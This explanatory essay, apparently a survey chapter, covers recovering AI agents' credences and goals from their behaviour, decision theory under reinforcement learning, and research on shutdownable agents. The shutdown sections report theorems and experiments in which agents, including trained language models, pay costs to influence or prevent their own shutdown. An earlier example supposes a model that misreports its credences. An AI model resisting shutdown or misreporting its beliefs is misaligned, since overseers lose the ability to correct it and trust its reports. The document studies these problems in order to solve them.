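The models tested were GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The four medical tasks concerned heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children, and the models could defer instead of making a diagnosis. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the strict test of independence. Knowing a model's decisions improved predictions by an average of 15% for Llama and between 5% and 6% for the other three, though for DeepSeek and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning the improvement wasn't reliably different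 from zero. The task mattered as much as the model, with an average improvement of 16% for heart disease but only 2% for fever.

Yamin and colleagues say that an agent that fails this test must have information that its stated probabilities leave out. Imprecise reporting alone can cause this. A model that rounds 0.27 and 0.33 to 0.3 in its answers but acts on the unrounded figures will fail, as will one whose stated probability varies from session to session around a steadier credence. Imprecision could therefore explain a small failure, but it is a weaker explanation for one as large as Llama's on the diabetes task, where knowing its decisions improved predictions by about 30%.

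An agent could also pass the independence test by stating random probabilities and making random decisions. Yamin and colleagues therefore require that, as the stated probability of disease rises, the model's choices shift towards actions that are more valuable if the patient is ill. The choices reliably did so in 9 of the 16 combinations, and in 6 more the results were consistent with choices never shifting the wrong way. Only Llama's decisions about fever clearly violated this condition.

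A model can meet both conditions even if its probabilities violate the laws of probability. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that a patient has a symptom, and puts the probability of disease at 0.4 with the symptom and 0.2 without it. It should then put the overall probability of disease at 0.3. Yamin and colleagues compared the models' answers to questions of this kind, and found much larger discrepancies than in a standard statistical model fitted to the true probabilities. The models that did best on the tests of action didn't necessarily do best on this one.

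Yamin and colleagues prove that when a model's stated probabilities and actions meet both conditions, some noisy maximiser of expected utility could hold those probabilities as its credences and behave exactly as the model did. But other credences may fit equally well. Suppose a model treats missing an illness as four times as bad as a false alarm, so that it diagnoses the disease whenever its credence is above 0.2, but it always reports half its credence. Its reports would pass both tests. An observer who took the reports as its credences would see it diagnosing the disease above 0.1, and would conclude that it treated a missed illness as nine times as bad. Comparing the reports with how many patients were ill might show that the figures were too low, but a model that sincerely underestimated the risk would produce the same record.

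## What can be recovered from the policy of a competent agent?

We can separate what an agent believes from what it wants by assuming that it is good at a task with a known goal. If a doctor reliably cures as many patients as possible, the doctor's choices must fit the actual cure rates, so we can work out the rates from the choices. This assumption of competence replaces the rationality axioms in the earlier theorems, and we can measure competence by counting successes.

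An agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations, and any goal it has received, to an action. The aim is to use the policy to recover a world model, which describes how the world responds to actions.

### Finding the switch point

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates the method with an agent that chooses between two treatments. For a concrete version, suppose a disease has two types and the agent can't see which one a patient has.

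| | Type-1 patients | Type-0 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | cures 80% | cures 20% |
| Treatment 2 | cures 30% | unknown |

We control the share of type-1 patients and tell the agent what it is. The agent gives treatment 2 when few patients have type 1, and treatment 1 when many do. Suppose it switches when the types are evenly mixed. If it always picks the better treatment, the two must be equally good at that point. Writing c for the unknown cure rate:

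0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × c

So c is 0.7, and treatment 2 cures 70% of type-0 patients.

The answer is less precise if the agent makes mistakes. An agent's regret is how far it falls short of the best available policy. If its regret can be up to 5 percentage points in cure rate, the two treatments need only be within 5 points of each other when the agent switches between them. Treatment 2 could then cure anywhere from 60% to 80% of type-0 patients.

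### A theorem about robust agents

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an observer can repeat this procedure to recover a causal model of everything that affects the agent's utility. Like Halpern and Piermont, they represent the environment as variables linked by cause and effect, but they start from the agent's success rather than its indifferences. The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision. Its utility depends on that decision and on some of the variables.

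The proof assumes that the observer knows the utility function. It also assumes that the decision doesn't affect any variable the utility depends on, which is true of labeling X-rays but not of steering a car. The third assumption is that no single decision is best in every possible environment, since otherwise the agent could ignore the environment. Finally, the agent must have low regret under every "local" intervention and know which intervention is in force. A local intervention might fix a variable at some value, shift it, swap its values or hide it from the agent. The observer can also choose between interventions at random, with odds that the agent knows.

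If we know the utility function, we know how well each treatment works for each type, but not what determines a patient's type. Suppose we want to find out whether diet affects it, and the four cure rates are as above, with 70% in the empty cell. Treatment 1 is then better exactly when more than half the patients have type 1.

Suppose the agent gives treatment 1 when more than half of the patients are type 1. If we put every patient on a salty diet and the agent gives treatment 1, then more than half of them are type 1. To find the exact share, p, we mix two interventions. We give each patient the salty diet with probability q, and otherwise make them type 0. The share of type-1 patients is now qp, and the agent switches treatments when qp is 0.5. If it switches at q = 0.625, then p is 0.8. If we repeat the procedure with a bland diet and the agent switches at q = 0.833, then the share of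 type-1 patients on that diet is 0.6, so diet affects type.

With an optimal agent, this procedure recovers the causal graph and all its probabilities exactly in almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but not its average. If the agent has a small regret, the error in each probability grows in proportion to the regret, and we may miss weak causal links. With a regret of up to 0.1, the share of type-1 patients could be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.96 on the salty diet and from 0.48 to 0.72 on the bland one. These ranges overlap, so we could no longer tell whether diet matters.

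Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can achieve low regret under all these interventions. They tested the recovery method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables.

The theorem demands much more competence than any real agent is likely to have, since the agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer interventions would still reveal part of the causal model. They also expect the result to extend to decisions that affect the environment. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title claims that the result holds "even under mediation".

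Richens and Everitt's definition of regret assumes causal decision theory, because they calculate expected utility by intervening on the decision while leaving its causes as they were. In Newcomb's problem, this gives efficacy values, so an agent that takes one box has a regret of $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains. An agent that takes both has no regret, but we can't infer anything from its choice about its credence that the opaque box is full. Taking both is best whether the box is full or empty, so the agent makes the same choice whatever its credence.

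### Goals that take many steps

A year later, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents whose actions do change the environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can reach any state from any other. In each state, each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. The agent sees which state it is in, and the observer sets its goals.

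Suppose a robot can push a door that opens with an unknown probability. To succeed, it must either press a green button and then have the door open at most r times in ten pushes, or press a red button and then have it open more than r times. Its first press commits it to one of these options. If the door opens 60% of the time, the chance of more than five openings is 63%, and the chance of more than six is 38%. A robot that maximises its chance of success therefore presses red when r is 5 and green when r is 6. An observer who sees the robot switch from red to green between these two values can infer that the door opens between about 55% and 65% of the time.

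Richens and colleagues allow the agent a failure rate δ. For every goal up to a certain depth, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence of subgoals. If p is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the observer can estimate p with an error of at most:

√( 2p(1 − p) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)] )

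For p = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.2, the bound is √(0.5/40), or about 0.11. The bound is the same for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 at a depth of 401, so even an agent that usually fails must have a policy that fits the environment closely if it can pursue long enough goals. The bound is less useful for rare events. If p is 0.01, with the same n and δ as in the first example, the error could be 0.022, more than twice the probability.

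To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on records of random behaviour in it. Agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. Yet the average error of the recovered probabilities was low and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, matching the scaling in the bound. This is encouraging, but the environment was tiny compared with anything a language model deals with.

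The theorem applies only to agents that can pursue goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that is optimal only for the immediate results of its actions reveals no useful bound on any transition probability. For example, if the goal is to open the door now, and one lever is more likely to open it than another, the agent pulls the better lever whether the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.8. The either-or goal reveals more because it makes the agent compare two different events, much as Savage compared rain with drawing certain tickets from a hat.

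An agent that can pursue many goals may still know less about causes than an agent that adapts to interventions. Suppose the state of the environment includes the air pressure and a barometer reading. An agent can learn how the two change together from one moment to the next, and use this to reach any goal, even if we can't determine from its policy which affects the other. Richens and Everitt's agent has to know which affects the other, because it must adapt when someone tampers with the barometer.

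### True probabilities and believed ones

The credences that Savage's theorem recovers need not be accurate. Richens and colleagues give the example of a policy that picks actions at random. We may be able to assign it a world model and a utility function, but an agent can act at random without learning anything about the world. Their theorem instead recovers the true probabilities, and applies only to agents that succeed.

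The two theorems also require different information about the agent. Savage's theorem requires a complete ranking of acts, including impossible ones, whereas a policy shows only which action the agent ranks highest. But Savage's theorem also recovers utilities, while the theorem of Richens and colleagues requires the observer to know the agent's goals in advance.

To recover the agent's beliefs, an observer can adapt the theorem by assuming that the agent succeeds according to its own world model. Suppose the robot thinks that the door opens 90% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. It will press the red button when r is 8, because it puts the chance of more than eight openings at 74%. The true chance is under 5%, so the robot isn't competent and the original theorem doesn't apply. The adapted theorem does, and the observer recovers a figure close to 90%, with the same bound on the error.

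Richens and colleagues suggest that this version may appeal as a representation theorem because it tolerates an agent that plans imperfectly. A significant drawback is that, although we can measure how often the robot actually succeeds, we can't check how well it does according to its own model unless we already have that model. The observer has to assume that the agent is consistent, as with Savage's axioms.

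Even in the original version, it isn't obvious that the agent believes the recovered model. The theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment. As Levine says of the 2024 theorem, this leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally. Richens and colleagues likewise don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan. They add that an agent might know more than its policy reveals, for example if it understands the environment but plans badly. Researchers might find this knowledge by examining a network's internal activity when a method based on behaviour doesn't find it.

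### Random policies and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption for failure rates below one half. The rate must be below one half because a robot that tossed a coin to choose between the green and red buttons could achieve at least half the best possible chance of success on every either-or goal, and we could learn nothing from its choices. Allowing randomness also weakens the guarantee. For p = 0.5, a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.2, Cifuentes's error bound is about 0.21 instead of 0.11.

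Cifuentes also finds simpler goals that work for agents that don't randomise. Suppose the robot can succeed by pressing green and having the door open on the next push, or by pressing red and having it stay shut on the next two. If an optimal robot presses green, then p is at least (1 − p)², so the door opens at least 38% of the time. Varying how many times in a row the door must open or stay shut narrows the range, and the error shrinks in proportion to log n/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

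More strangely, Cifuentes's theorem for random policies still holds when the agent can't see what state it is in. Even a robot in complete darkness would have to know how often the door opens. The theorem still holds because the goals refer to the true states, so the robot can succeed without noticing. The robot also has unlimited time, so after the first press it can move at random and will eventually push the door ten times. Only the choice of button requires any knowledge. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the robot observes, it could be optimal in the dark without knowing anything about the door.

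In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) takes up that case by testing the agent on predictions about its future observations. Different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations, so low regret doesn't determine the transition probabilities without further assumptions. But low regret does require the agent's memory to distinguish between histories that call for clearly different predictions. This seems the more realistic result for an agent with limited senses, since we would normally judge its success by things that both we and the agent could observe.

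Nayebi also replaces the limit on the agent's worst failure with a limit on its average regret. This fits the agents in the 20-state experiment, which did well overall but failed completely at some goals. To interpret the recovered probabilities causally, Nayebi assumes that choosing an action amounts to intervening. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues adopted much the same assumption as an axiom. Even with this assumption, the probabilities don't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. If each of two levers opens the door half the time, we can't tell whether the second would have opened it on the occasions when the first did.

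All these methods assume the policy is known. An observer of a real agent usually sees only a sample of its actions, and Levine lists as an open problem how many samples would be enough for Richens and Everitt's method to recover a causal model.

### Recovering the goal instead

An observer who knows how the environment works but not what the agent wants can try inverse reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains an agent to maximise a reward, a number that scores what happens at each step. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the agent's behaviour and looks for the reward. Richens and colleagues describe the environment, the goal and the policy as a triangle in which any two determine the third, although the policy and the environment determine the goal only loosely, even when the agent is optimal.

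Doubling every reward, for instance, leaves the best policy unchanged. We can also add a reward of 3 whenever a delivery robot enters the kitchen and subtract 3 whenever it leaves. If every delivery starts and ends outside the kitchen, the total reward for each delivery stays the same. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour.

Watching an agent in more than one environment helps us work out what it wants. If someone walks to a café that sells both coffee and cake, we don't know which they want, but we might find out by seeing where they go when the cake is sold across the street instead. Richens and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that an observer can fully determine the reward only by knowing the best policy in several environments. Richens and colleagues similarly find that one goal isn't enough to determine the environment.

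Preferences are harder to recover in practice because people and machines make mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann treat behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions, perhaps badly. A chess player who keeps losing may want to win but play poorly, may want to lose and be good at it, or may want only to make exactly those moves and do so perfectly. All three explanations predict the same games.

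Armstrong and Mindermann prove that we can't rely on simplicity to pick out the sensible explanation of an agent's behaviour. Once we have described what the agent does, we need only a few more words to add that it wants to do exactly that. A realistic account has to describe both what the agent wants and how it goes wrong, so it is unlikely to be shorter. To choose the realistic account, an observer needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and these can't come from the behaviour alone.

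Richens and his coauthors avoid the problem by fixing in advance both the agent's goal, which the observer supplies, and its failure rate, which limits its mistakes. This is reasonable when someone has set the agent a task and can score the results, but much less so when nobody has given it a task and we want to know what its goal is. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, an agent's goal and world model cannot be recovered together from its behaviour, even in principle.

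### Any system can look like an agent

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) shows how wide the choice of interpretations is. "The intentional stance" is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as though it had beliefs and goals. In the paper, an observer is assumed to know a system's entire policy, including how it would respond to inputs it never receives. The observer looks for an imaginary environment, with some event that counts as success, in which that policy maximises the chance of at least one success. This environment represents the system's beliefs and its goal together.

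Every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, if an interpretation makes success impossible whatever the system does, every policy is optimal, including a rock's. An interpretation is more informative if it makes the system's policy the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system has an interpretation of this kind exactly when it never acts at random. A deterministic thermostat therefore has one, and so does a machine that plays a fixed tune. Such systems may still have many other interpretations.

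They also find that the beliefs we attribute may have to change in an odd way. Suppose a stranded sailor has one chance to call on each of two radio channels and can't hear any reply. The sailor's credence is 0.7 that the coastguard is listening on channel 1 and 0.3 that it is on channel 2. After calling on channel 1, the sailor should switch to channel 2, because if channel 1 was right, the message has already got through. An observer could take this to mean that the sailor now believes the coastguard is on channel 2. Yet the sailor has heard nothing, and would probably still say that channel 1 was more likely.

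In what McGregor and colleagues call "value-laden filtering", the attributed beliefs update by Bayes's rule, but as though the system had also learned that it hadn't succeeded yet. They show that we can always choose another interpretation that gives the same chances of success and updates on the evidence alone. For the sailor, we could count only the first message that gets through as a success. Both interpretations fit the policy, but they attribute different beliefs to the sailor after the first call.

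### Predicting behaviour in a new setting

It matters which interpretation is true because different interpretations can give different predictions, as Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that an AI system has a causal world model, maximises a utility we can measure, and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where we observe it. They call such a system "grounded" and ask what it will do after someone intervenes in that environment.

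Bellot and colleagues give an example in which a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also influences. We know how often each treatment works, and how often patients with each level of blood pressure recover. Treatment A helps 60% of patients and treatment B helps 40%, so the AI gives treatment A. We want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a level that only 40% of the original patients had. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both match everything we have observed but predict different outcomes for patients who take the drug.

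| | Original patients, either model | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A helps | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Treatment B helps | 40% | 20% | 80% |

Either model could be the AI's own, so we can't tell which treatment it will choose. The uncertainty arises because nobody has seen how the 60% of patients who originally had a different blood pressure would respond at the new level. The other 40% already had that blood pressure, and all of them recovered on treatment A. With the drug, the recovery rate on A could therefore be anywhere from 40%, if none of the 60% would recover, to 100%, if all of them would. The same reasoning gives a range of 20% to 80% for treatment B.

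If 90% of the original patients had had that blood pressure, only the other 10% would be in doubt. Suppose 80% of all patients on A had that level and recovered, compared with 30% of those on B. The ranges would be 80% to 90% for A and 30% to 40% for B, so we could be sure the AI would choose A. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision, and prove that whenever the condition fails, some model consistent with the observations favours that decision. They also prove that behaviour alone can't show whether an AI system regards its own decisions as fair or harmful.

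These limits are consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorem, by which an agent's choices reveal an entire causal model, because the two results assume the observer has seen different things. Richens and Everitt's observer watches the agent succeed under every local intervention, including the drug that fixes blood pressure, while Bellot and colleagues' observer has watched it only in its original environment and wants to know what it will do elsewhere. A developer deciding whether to release a system is usually in the second position. Tests under more interventions would narrow the range of possible models, but the developer would have to think of the relevant interventions before the system encountered them in use.

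## Can the conditions be built or trained into an agent?

A developer who wants to know what an agent believes and desires could try to make it satisfy the theorems' conditions, by design or by training. Competition might also produce agents that satisfy the conditions, if agents that violate them lose out to agents that don't.

### Writing the numbers into the program

In the classical design that Levine describes, the agent has an explicit world model and a utility function over complete courses of events. It updates its credences by Bayes's rule and follows the policy with the highest expected utility. Because it ranks every option by a single number, its preferences are complete and transitive. They also satisfy independence and P2, because each number is an average weighted by the same probability function. An observer can read the agent's credences and utilities from its program, without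 using a representation theorem. The observer could also read the decision rule there and check whether the agent conditions on its acts or treats them as interventions.

Exact updating usually takes too much computation. If the world has 40 hidden yes-or-no features, the agent has to sum over about a trillion states. An agent can instead approximate the exact answer by adopting the closest belief in some simple family. Suppose an agent knows that exactly one of two switches is on and has no evidence about which, but its simple beliefs must treat the switches as independent. On the measure of closeness that Levine describes, the closest belief is certainty that one particular switch is on. Any less extreme belief would give some probability to both being on or both being off, which the agent has ruled out. The agent will then bet as if its credence that this switch is on were 1, even though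 its world model implies a credence of 0.5.

Planning can also fail. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may learn the optimal values perfectly and still not take the actions that optimise them. For instance, an agent with time to examine only ten of a thousand plans may never consider the best one. Its choices wouldn't reliably reveal its utilities, even though its program would still contain them.

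A neural network that scores outcomes still gives each one a number, so the ranking stays transitive, but the developer may not know what the number measures. Levine warns that an agent trained to maximise a reward often doesn't end up with that reward as its utility function, especially if it operates in a different environment from the one it was trained in. We therefore can't infer such an agent's utility function from its reward function.

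### Rewriting a model's utilities

Mazeika and colleagues tried to replace a language model's utilities with those of a citizens' assembly. They used language models to simulate the assembly, with profiles drawn from US census data, and recorded how the simulated citizens chose between pairs of outcomes. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to give answers in the same proportions. On test questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its political bias also fell, which suggests that it learned more than the answers to particular questions.

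The change is less impressive outside paired choices. In open-ended questions, the model chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% afterwards. Mazeika and colleagues think the training mostly preserved the model's use of its utilities, but the new utilities failed to predict 70% of its open-ended answers. The experiment also didn't test whether the model would work harder for outcomes the assembly favoured.

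Training a model to match an assembly's majority preferences also doesn't guarantee that its preferences will be coherent. Suppose three citizens rank policies A, B, and C from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two citizens prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A model that learned these majority preferences perfectly would have cyclic preferences.

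A developer could reward consistency directly, for example by penalising preference cycles. But a model that always preferred whichever option came first in the alphabet would satisfy transitivity and so never be penalised. Its fitted utilities would predict new choices well, but we could learn nothing from them about what it would do in other tasks.

### What reward teaches in Newcomb's problem

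Reinforcement learning can also influence which decision theory an agent appears to follow. A value-based agent estimates the average reward that follows each action and increasingly favours the action with the highest estimate. In 2021, James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse studied such agents in environments that respond to the agent's policy, as a predictor might. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), they proved that these agents can converge only to ratifiable policies and may fail to converge to an optimal one. A policy is ratifiable if every action it sometimes takes is optimal given that policy.

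Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem many times and takes one box with probability p. The predictor knows p but can't foresee the agent's random choice in any round, so it fills the opaque box with probability p.

| p | Average reward after taking one box | Average reward after taking both | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 if it ever tried | $1,000,000 |
| 0.95 | $950,000 | $951,000 | $950,050 |
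| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0 | $0 if it ever tried | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever the policy, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, so the only ratifiable policy is always to take both, which also has the lowest overall average payoff. An agent that occasionally experiments will find that taking both boxes pays slightly better and will shift towards doing so. Each shift lowers the average amount in the opaque box, but the agent can't detect this by comparing the two actions, because both averages fall together. Learning to take both boxes may be slow, because when p is 0.95, the contents of the opaque box vary so much that the agent would need hundreds of thousands of tries with each action to detect a $1,000 difference reliably.

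Some environments have no stable action to learn. Suppose Death reads the policy of the man choosing between Aleppo and Damascus, and goes to each city with the same probability as the man does. The city the man favours is then more dangerous. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, but a learner that always moves towards the safer city may keep overshooting this policy and never settle on it.

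In both examples the agent compares actions while holding the policy, and therefore the prediction, fixed, as a causal decision theorist would. But the result depends on what the predictor can foresee. If it forecasts each individual choice with 90% accuracy, the average rewards approach $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. These are the news values, so the same agent learns to take one box. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that basic learning agents facing a version of Newcomb's problem adopted the action with the highest expected utility, a solution the paper contrasts with causal decision theory.

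So we can't conclude that reinforcement learning produces causal or evidential reasoners. It produces a habit that suits the training environment, and the agent may have no beliefs about causes. The theorem may still matter for language models. If a model plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy and each samples its answer independently, the copy cooperates equally often whichever answer the model gives. Answers that defect therefore earn more, and training that compares individual answers will favour them. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports a shift in this direction after Kimi K2.6 was trained on games against a copy.

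An agent trained instead by comparing the overall average rewards of whole policies would learn the opposite, always to take one box. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents* develops an agent that evaluates policies more directly, by their lowest expected reward among the possibilities the agent considers. Such an agent need not have a single probability function that an observer could recover.

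### Does exploitation force agents to be coherent?

Levine mentions selection as a reason to expect agents to maximise expected utility. For example, an agent with cyclic preferences can lose money to a money pump, so competition may favour agents without cycles. The first step of the general argument is that an agent that violates an axiom would accept some series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards. The second is that someone will offer it those trades. The third is that agents that lose resources this way will be less likely to survive, or developers will be less likely to keep using them.

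The second step is doubtful for many violations, since an agent loses nothing from a cycle that nobody finds. An agent that sees the whole series of trades coming may also refuse the first one. Even the first step is hard to establish for violations of completeness. The donor from the earlier example has no preference between helping two people learn to read and helping two people live to sixty, even when the reading project comes with free books. The donor starts with reading and books, and is willing to swap this for longer lives, then swap longer lives for reading without books. After two swaps that each seemed acceptable, the donor has lost the books and gained nothing.

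But the donor can avoid this loss without filling the gap, by never choosing an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. Having given up reading with books, the donor will refuse reading without them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has used a rule of this kind to argue that agents can have incomplete preferences without being exploitable. In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025), Adam Bales also rejects the inference from avoiding exploitation to maximising expected utility. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) cites Bales's paper for its challenges to treating artificial agents as goal-maximisers.

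One reply is that the rule makes choices depend on the past in an odd way. Two donors could have the same project and the same offer, but only one would be free to accept, because of what that donor gave up earlier. This makes the donors' preferences harder to infer, though it isn't a loss.

A better reply is that gaps in an agent's preferences can leave it worse off even when nobody exploits them. Suppose the donor will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. One would give up a new reader to help ten more people live to sixty. The other would give up one of those longer lives to teach ten more people to read. A donor who refuses any swap they don't clearly prefer will refuse both. Planning to accept either offer would yield, on average, 4.5 more readers and 4.5 more long lives than refusing both, so the donor has a reason to adopt some exchange rate between the two goods.

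This pressure doesn't determine the rate, though, because the donor would accept both offers at any rate between ten readers per life and ten lives per reader. If the donor picked one of these rates to avoid missing such opportunities, an observer might mistake it for a settled view about the relative value of literacy and long life.

Selection doesn't clearly favour causal decision theory either. In the repeated Newcomb's problem, a population of agents that always take one box would become far richer than a population of agents that always take both. Competition between policies would therefore favour one-boxing, even though value-based learning trains each agent to take both boxes.

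### Training an agent to have gaps

Some researchers think that completeness would make artificial agents dangerous. Thorstad describes an earlier theorem of Thornley's about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. Under six assumptions, including transitivity, an agent that prefers what it expects if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. Indifference is a fragile solution, because an agent that is indifferent between running for a short time and running for a long time will prefer the long time as soon as it offers slightly more. If the agent instead has a gap in its preferences between the two, a slight improvement to the long option won't make the agent prefer it.

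Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. He proves that, together with other conditions, this leads an agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. When two options X and Y could lead to the same lengths, the agent prefers X if:

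Σ u(X given length l) > Σ u(Y given length l)

An example from *Towards Shutdownable Agents* shows how this differs from ordinary expected utility. An AI system is summarizing a legal case and can spend time on a script that makes a later shutdown more likely.

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't write the script | 65% chance, score 3 | 35% chance, score 9 | 5.10 | 12 |
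| Write the script | 25% chance, score 1 | 75% chance, score 7 | 5.50 | 8 |

An agent that maximises its expected score writes the script, whereas Thornley's agent doesn't, because the script lowers the score at each length.

To train such agents, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, repeat the same task and reduce the reward when the agent keeps choosing the same length:

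reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here i is the round number, k is the number of available lengths, and a is the number of times the agent has already chosen the length it now chooses. The agent's score is c, the best possible score at that length is m, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, a perfect score in the second round earns about 0.95 if the agent repeats its first length and 1.05 if it switches. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths. It earns the most by choosing each length equally often and scoring as well as possible at whichever length it chooses.

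Thornley et al. (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, first tried this reward on simple agents that move around a grid. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks to collect coins on many grids and tested them on 200 new ones. Agents trained with this reward collected 74% of the coin value available at the length they chose, compared with 64% to 67% for agents trained with an ordinary reward. On a scale where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means choosing two lengths equally often, the agents trained with this reward scored 0.75 to 0.77, and the ordinary agents scored 0.

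Language models were harder to assess. In October 2026, an update to *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported that option order had caused part of the original effect, so the researchers repeated the experiment with larger models and random option orders. Scores for varying the length ranged from 0.65 to 0.88, when perfect randomising would score about 0.90. Models trained with an ordinary reward scored at most 0.06. Both kinds of model almost always chose the better work at a given length.

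The researchers also tested the models on decisions outside the training, like the one about the script. The figures show how often each model paid to influence when shutdown happened.

| Model | Ordinary reward | Reward for varying length | Ordinary reward, small gain | Reward for varying length, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
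| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

The training carried over only partly to new decisions. Random answering can't fully explain the change, because it would push the figures towards 50%, and two of them fell below that when there was little to gain. The models also influenced shutdown at least 94% of the time when doing so improved the score at some length without lowering it at another. Yet in the main test, every model still accepted a loss to influence shutdown in most of its answers. The training didn't reward the conditions other than the gap that Thornley's proof requires. The models may also have learned the gap only for questions like the ones they trained on.

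### What the gaps cost

Thorstad objects that these agents perform badly when a longer run would be useful. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect a coin worth 4. An agent that randomises equally between the short and long runs averages 3. If the second coin were worth 100, the agent would average 51, almost half less than it could have collected. Thorstad compares this agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes.

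Thornley's agent treats its shutdown time as a state outside its control. The student who decided that studying was pointless, whether she was going to pass or fail, made the same mistake about passing. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one, and Thornley argues that the agents can still be useful in practice. An agent that acts as though it can't affect when it is shut down loses nothing if it really can't, but it loses the most when an ordinary agent would have a reason to resist shutdown.

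These agents' choices are also easy to misread. An agent could be certain that the script would delay shutdown and still decline to write it. An observer who assumed that the agent maximised its expected score might wrongly conclude that it doubted the script would work.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for giving up continuity as well. For example, an agent could rank options first by whether they obey a shutdown instruction, and use everything else only to break ties. No benefit would then justify any chance of disobedience. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function can't represent this ranking.

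### Conditions that no training can instil

Developers can discourage cycles in training by penalising the few choices that reveal one. They can't do the same for violations of atomlessness, because no finite set of choices reveals one. Computers also store numbers with limited precision. An agent that stored its credences to three decimal places would record the probability of ten heads in a row as 0.001 and that of eleven as 0, so it would treat eleven heads in a row as impossible.

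A developer can still approximate the condition by storing more digits and adding more coin tosses to the agent's world model. Twenty tosses split every possibility into about a million equally likely parts, which locates any credence to within a millionth if the agent compares the parts accurately. Savage's theorem requires endless splitting only to narrow that range to a single number. And if Armendt and Joyce are right that an agent's attitudes need only fit inside a structure that meets the condition, a developer has no reason to train the condition itself. The agent's finite set of comparisons would only need to be one that some atomless ranking could extend.
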